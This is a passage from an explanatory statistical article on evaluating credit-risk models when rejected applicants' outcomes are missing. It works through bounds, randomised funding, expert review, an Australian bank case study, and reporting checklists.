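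Credit-card records are a rougher check. In stratum B, 25% of unfunded applicants defaulted on a card, compared with 22.5% of funded ones. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 11, which does not rule out a substantial gap.

### Random funding and random testing

The lender can estimate p0 directly by letting its officers decide as usual and then funding a random sample of the applicants they declined. Suppose it does this for 100 applicants in stratum B and 40 of them default. Their risk of 0.40 is 1.33 times the observed risk of 0.30, and the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.87. This result supports an upper multiple of 2 in B but gives no information about A.

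The experiment costs money because, with the payoffs from the section on individual risk, funding applicants with a 40% risk pays 0.05 less per person than rejecting them. A hospital could similarly test a random sample of patients whom doctors chose not to test. For bail, releasing people whom judges wanted to detain is harder to justify, so the random assignment of judges may be the only available source of variation.

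Random approval also misses some people. An applicant who turned down the lender's offer remains unfunded even if the lender approves everyone.

An institution often has randomised data only on an overall average. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) develops a statistical test that uses a randomised trial to detect confounding above a given strength in observational data. The lender can apply the same logic to a large random sample of all applicants. In the earlier scenario, 40% of unfunded applicants in A would default, four times the observed risk, and the two rates in B were equal. The sample would then show a default rate of 21.6%. If unfunded applicants default at most Γ times as often as funded ones in the same group, the overall rate can be at most 0.096 + 0.084Γ, so the sample would rule out every Γ below 1.43.

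The test gives a lower bound on the confounding. The smallest multiple that fits the trial is 1.43, but the true multiple in A is 4, so a lender that used 1.43 as its upper limit would set the limit too low.

### Expert judgement of missing outcomes

Experts can estimate outcomes that no experiment could reveal. Shen and colleagues used expert reviews of anonymised case summaries for the cardiac-arrest patients whose treatment ended before they could recover. The experts judged how likely each patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave the hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven answers that ranged from no chance to more likely than not. Each answer was tied to an interval of probabilities.

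Shen and colleagues treat the experts' answers as beliefs, not as the truth. Experts may disagree because some are mistaken or because the case is uncertain. In the paper's experiments, bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

A lender could use the spread of such answers to set the limits L(x) and U(x), but it should first check the reviewers' accuracy by including funded applications without identifying them. Suppose the reviewers put the average risk in B at 20% for funded applicants and 26% for unfunded ones, but 30% of the funded applicants defaulted. If the reviewers underestimate risk in the same proportion for both groups, the unfunded default rate is (26/20) × 30% = 39%.

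Reviewers who read only the file the model uses cannot know what an officer saw in the interview, so their ratio of 1.3 could reflect recorded traits that the strata are too coarse to capture. Reviewers who also read the officers' notes may defer to the original decision. The lender learns most from reviewers who have more information than the model uses but do not know what the officer decided.

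### The Australian bank's credit score

Rambachan and colleagues applied their methods to personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The figures here come from the May 2024 version of their paper, which they revised in November 2025. Rambachan (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*.

The data cover 372,346 applications from July 2017 to July 2019. The loans went up to 50,000 Australian dollars, with a median of 10,000, and the median interest rate offered was 14.9% a year. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of these loans defaulted within five months.

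Throughout, Rambachan and colleagues assume that unfunded applicants default at least as often as funded ones with the same traits. The bank may have rejected riskier applicants, which supports this assumption. But if its safest applicants took offers elsewhere, the lower multiple should be less than 1, and every range below would be at least as wide.

They first built a robust score, which ranks applicants by the estimated upper limit on their default risk. With an upper multiple of 2, this limit is μ1(x) × (1 + π0(x)). If two applicants have the same observed risk, the score therefore ranks the one the bank was less likely to fund as riskier. This penalises people the bank has less information about, including those it rejected by mistake.

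Compared with a benchmark score fitted only to funded loans, the robust score moved many applicants:

- Of those in the third-lowest tenth of risk under the benchmark, 13.8% moved to the riskier half.
- Of those in the fifth tenth, 18.7% moved to the three lowest or the three highest tenths.
- Of those in the eighth tenth, 4.7% moved to the safer half.

If the bank funded only the safest third of applications under each score, 10.1% of all applications would get a different decision. Both scores would fund the same number of people, so about 5% of applicants would gain a loan and 5% would lose one, and the robust score would replace about 15% of the borrowers. Some of this difference may be noise, because two scores fitted to different samples would also lead to some different decisions. The bank could measure the noise by fitting the same score to two halves of the data and counting how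 many decisions differ.

Income and the credit bureau score had zero weight in every version. Changing the multiple had large effects on the weights of occupation and recent missed payments. The number of credit-card applications had a nonzero weight only in the robust scores.

The score they evaluated was a random forest fitted only to funded loans. The results for all applications were:

| Measure | Γ = 1 | Larger upper multiple |
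|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 at Γ = 2 |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 at Γ = 1.5 |

They then split the applications at the median income. At Γ = 1, the squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median, 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above it. The lower-income group's error remains higher until Γ = 1.69, where its lowest possible error equals the highest possible error for the higher-income group.

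At the breakdown value of 1.69, the gap reaches zero only if the confounding is concentrated in one group. Broadly, unfunded higher-income applicants would have to default 1.69 times as often as funded ones, while the ratio for lower-income applicants stayed near 1. Confounding of the same strength in both groups might never close the gap. At a multiple above 1.69, the data would no longer establish a gap, but they would not show that the two errors are equal either.

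The AUC was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. At Γ = 1.25, the ranges were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653, respectively. These overlapping ranges don't rule out a difference, because either group's AUC could be more than 0.07 higher than the other's. Rambachan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that any difference in AUC is already ruled out at Γ = 1.25.

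### Two puzzles in the bank's figures

The squared error of 0.143 is hard to reconcile with a default rate of 2.0%. If the bank had scored everyone at 0.02, the squared error on funded loans would have been 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, about a seventh of the published figure. For the error to be 0.143, the typical score among people who repaid must have been at least 0.35.

One possible explanation is that the training procedure gave defaults extra weight, which analysts often do when an outcome is rare and which inflates the scores. The width of the bounds suggests that this is not the whole explanation. At Γ = 2 the bounds are 0.044 wide, and by the width formula from the section on bounds, this is the average of |1 − 2s(x)| × π0(x) × μ1(x). Because |1 − 2s(x)| is at most 1 and two-thirds of applications were unfunded, the average observed risk of the unfunded applicants must be at least 0.044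 ÷ 0.67 = 6.6%. If scores were typically about 0.35, |1 − 2s(x)| would be about 0.3 and the average observed risk about 22%, eleven times the rate among funded loans.

The evaluation data may therefore also have contained a larger share of defaults than the bank's loan book. If about 17% of the cases were defaults, a score that gave everyone 0.17 would have a squared error of about 0.14. This is an inference from the published numbers, which the paper does not explain. Without an explanation, the squared errors show how the bounds respond to Γ, but not how accurate the score would be at a default rate of 2%. The AUC is less affected, because it compares defaulters with repayers and does not depend on how many there are of each.

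The second puzzle is that the paper equates the value at Γ = 1 with the error among funded applications, 0.143 in both cases. At Γ = 1, unfunded applicants default as often as funded applicants with the same traits, but they may have different traits. For the invented lender, the funded-only error is 0.120 and the error at Γ = 1 is 0.138. In general,

funded-only error − error at Γ = 1 = Cov(π1(X), e(X)) ÷ E[π1(X)],

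where e(x) is the average squared error for funded cases with traits x and Cov is the covariance. The two errors are equal only if the cases that the bank tends to fund are neither easier nor harder to predict than the others. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring with synthetic data, performance estimated from accepted applicants alone was misleading.

The difference also seems to matter at the bank, judging by the errors for the two income groups. If half of all applications fall below the median income, the error over all applications should be about 0.153, halfway between 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. The published 0.143 would follow if only about 21% of cases came from the lower-income group. That could be true of funded loans, so 0.143 may be the error for funded loans only. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by reporting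 the error both for all applications and for funded loans.

### What to report

The next table is a checklist with the invented lender's entries for squared error, assuming the lender ran the random-funding experiment in stratum B.

| What to report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Cases and outcome | 1,000 past applicants; default if funded |
| Share with no recorded outcome | 36% (20% in A, 60% in B) |
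| Funded applicants only | 0.120 |
| Same default rates for funded and unfunded (Γ = 1) | 0.138 |
| No assumption | 0.100 to 0.292 |
| Simple comparison | 0.148 if everyone scored 0.18, at Γ = 1 |
| Assumed limit, as outcomes | Unfunded applicants default one to two times as often as funded ones with the same traits |
| Assumed limit, as decisions | Officers funded at least 67% of would-be defaulters in A and 25% in B |
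| Evidence for the limit | Hiding the stratum gives 1.56; random funding in B gives 0.95 to 1.87; no direct evidence for A |
| Bounds | 0.138 to 0.176 |
| 95% interval for the true squared error | 0.123 to 0.197 |
| Breakdown value for "below 0.15" | 1.31, ignoring sampling error; with it, the data do not support the claim even at Γ = 1 |

The evidence for the limit is weak in A. Moderately perceptive officers could produce a fourfold difference in default rates there, and the lender has no data to rule that out. It could lend to a random sample of rejected applicants in A, or report a second set of bounds with a higher multiple for A. With a multiple of 4 in A and 2 in B, the upper bound rises from 0.176 to 0.196.

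The lender should choose the limit and the evidence for it before calculating the bounds, because it could otherwise adjust the limit until the result looked good. It should also show the bounds over a range of multiples, so that a reader who disagrees with the chosen limit can use another one. A reader who wants to reproduce the figures will need the estimation details too:

- the models for π1(x) and μ1(x), the number of folds, and the variation between random splits
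- the smallest estimated selection probabilities and what the lender did about them
- any smoothing of the limits, and any cap on p0(x)
- for comparisons between groups, whether the limit applies within each group or only on average

### Failures the bounds do not cover

The limit on confounding concerns only the missing outcomes of past cases, so the bounds can be correct for those cases and still mislead about future ones.

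The bounds depend on the population, which may change. If the lender opened in the region where 70% of applicants belong to stratum B, the bounds on squared error would rise from 0.138–0.176 to 0.174–0.229. The lender can calculate this shift if it knows the new mix of applicants and if default rates within each stratum stay the same. It cannot calculate the effect of a recession in advance. If a recession raised default rates by half in both strata, the squared error would be 0.186 even with no confounding, above the old upper bound of 0.176.

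The recorded outcome may be wrong. At the Australian bank, a borrower who defaulted in the sixth month counts as having repaid. If the invented lender also stopped counting too early and missed a third of eventual defaults, the true default rates among funded applicants would be 0.15 and 0.45, and the squared error would again be 0.186. No value of Γ corrects this error, because it affects the funded applicants and Γ describes only the unfunded ones. In criminal justice, an arrest reflects police activity as well as behaviour, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still predict offending badly. Analysts need a separate limit on measurement error, or a better outcome measure.

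Decisions can also change behaviour. People may alter their applications to get a better score, and a loan may improve or damage a borrower's finances. The outcome also depends on the loan's terms, because a borrower who can repay at 10% interest may default at 15%. If the lender uses the model to set interest rates, past outcomes no longer represent those of the loans it makes.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies a lender that keeps retraining its model while the population responds. The lender trains on the recorded loss for accepted cases and a worst-case loss for rejected ones, based on limits on their risk. For a standard linear model, after one round of retraining, the distance from the model that complete data would give is at most a constant times the average of (1 − O) × (U − L), where O is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, and L and U are the lower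 and upper limits on risk. If the invented lender rejected everyone in stratum B, this average would be 0.4 with no assumption about risk, and 0.108 if the true risk were assumed to lie between 0.21 and 0.48.

The guarantee requires limits that are correct for the population the current model has produced. A limit the lender justified using last year's applicants may be wrong once applicants have adapted. Continuing to fund a small random sample of rejected applicants each year would show whether the limit still holds.
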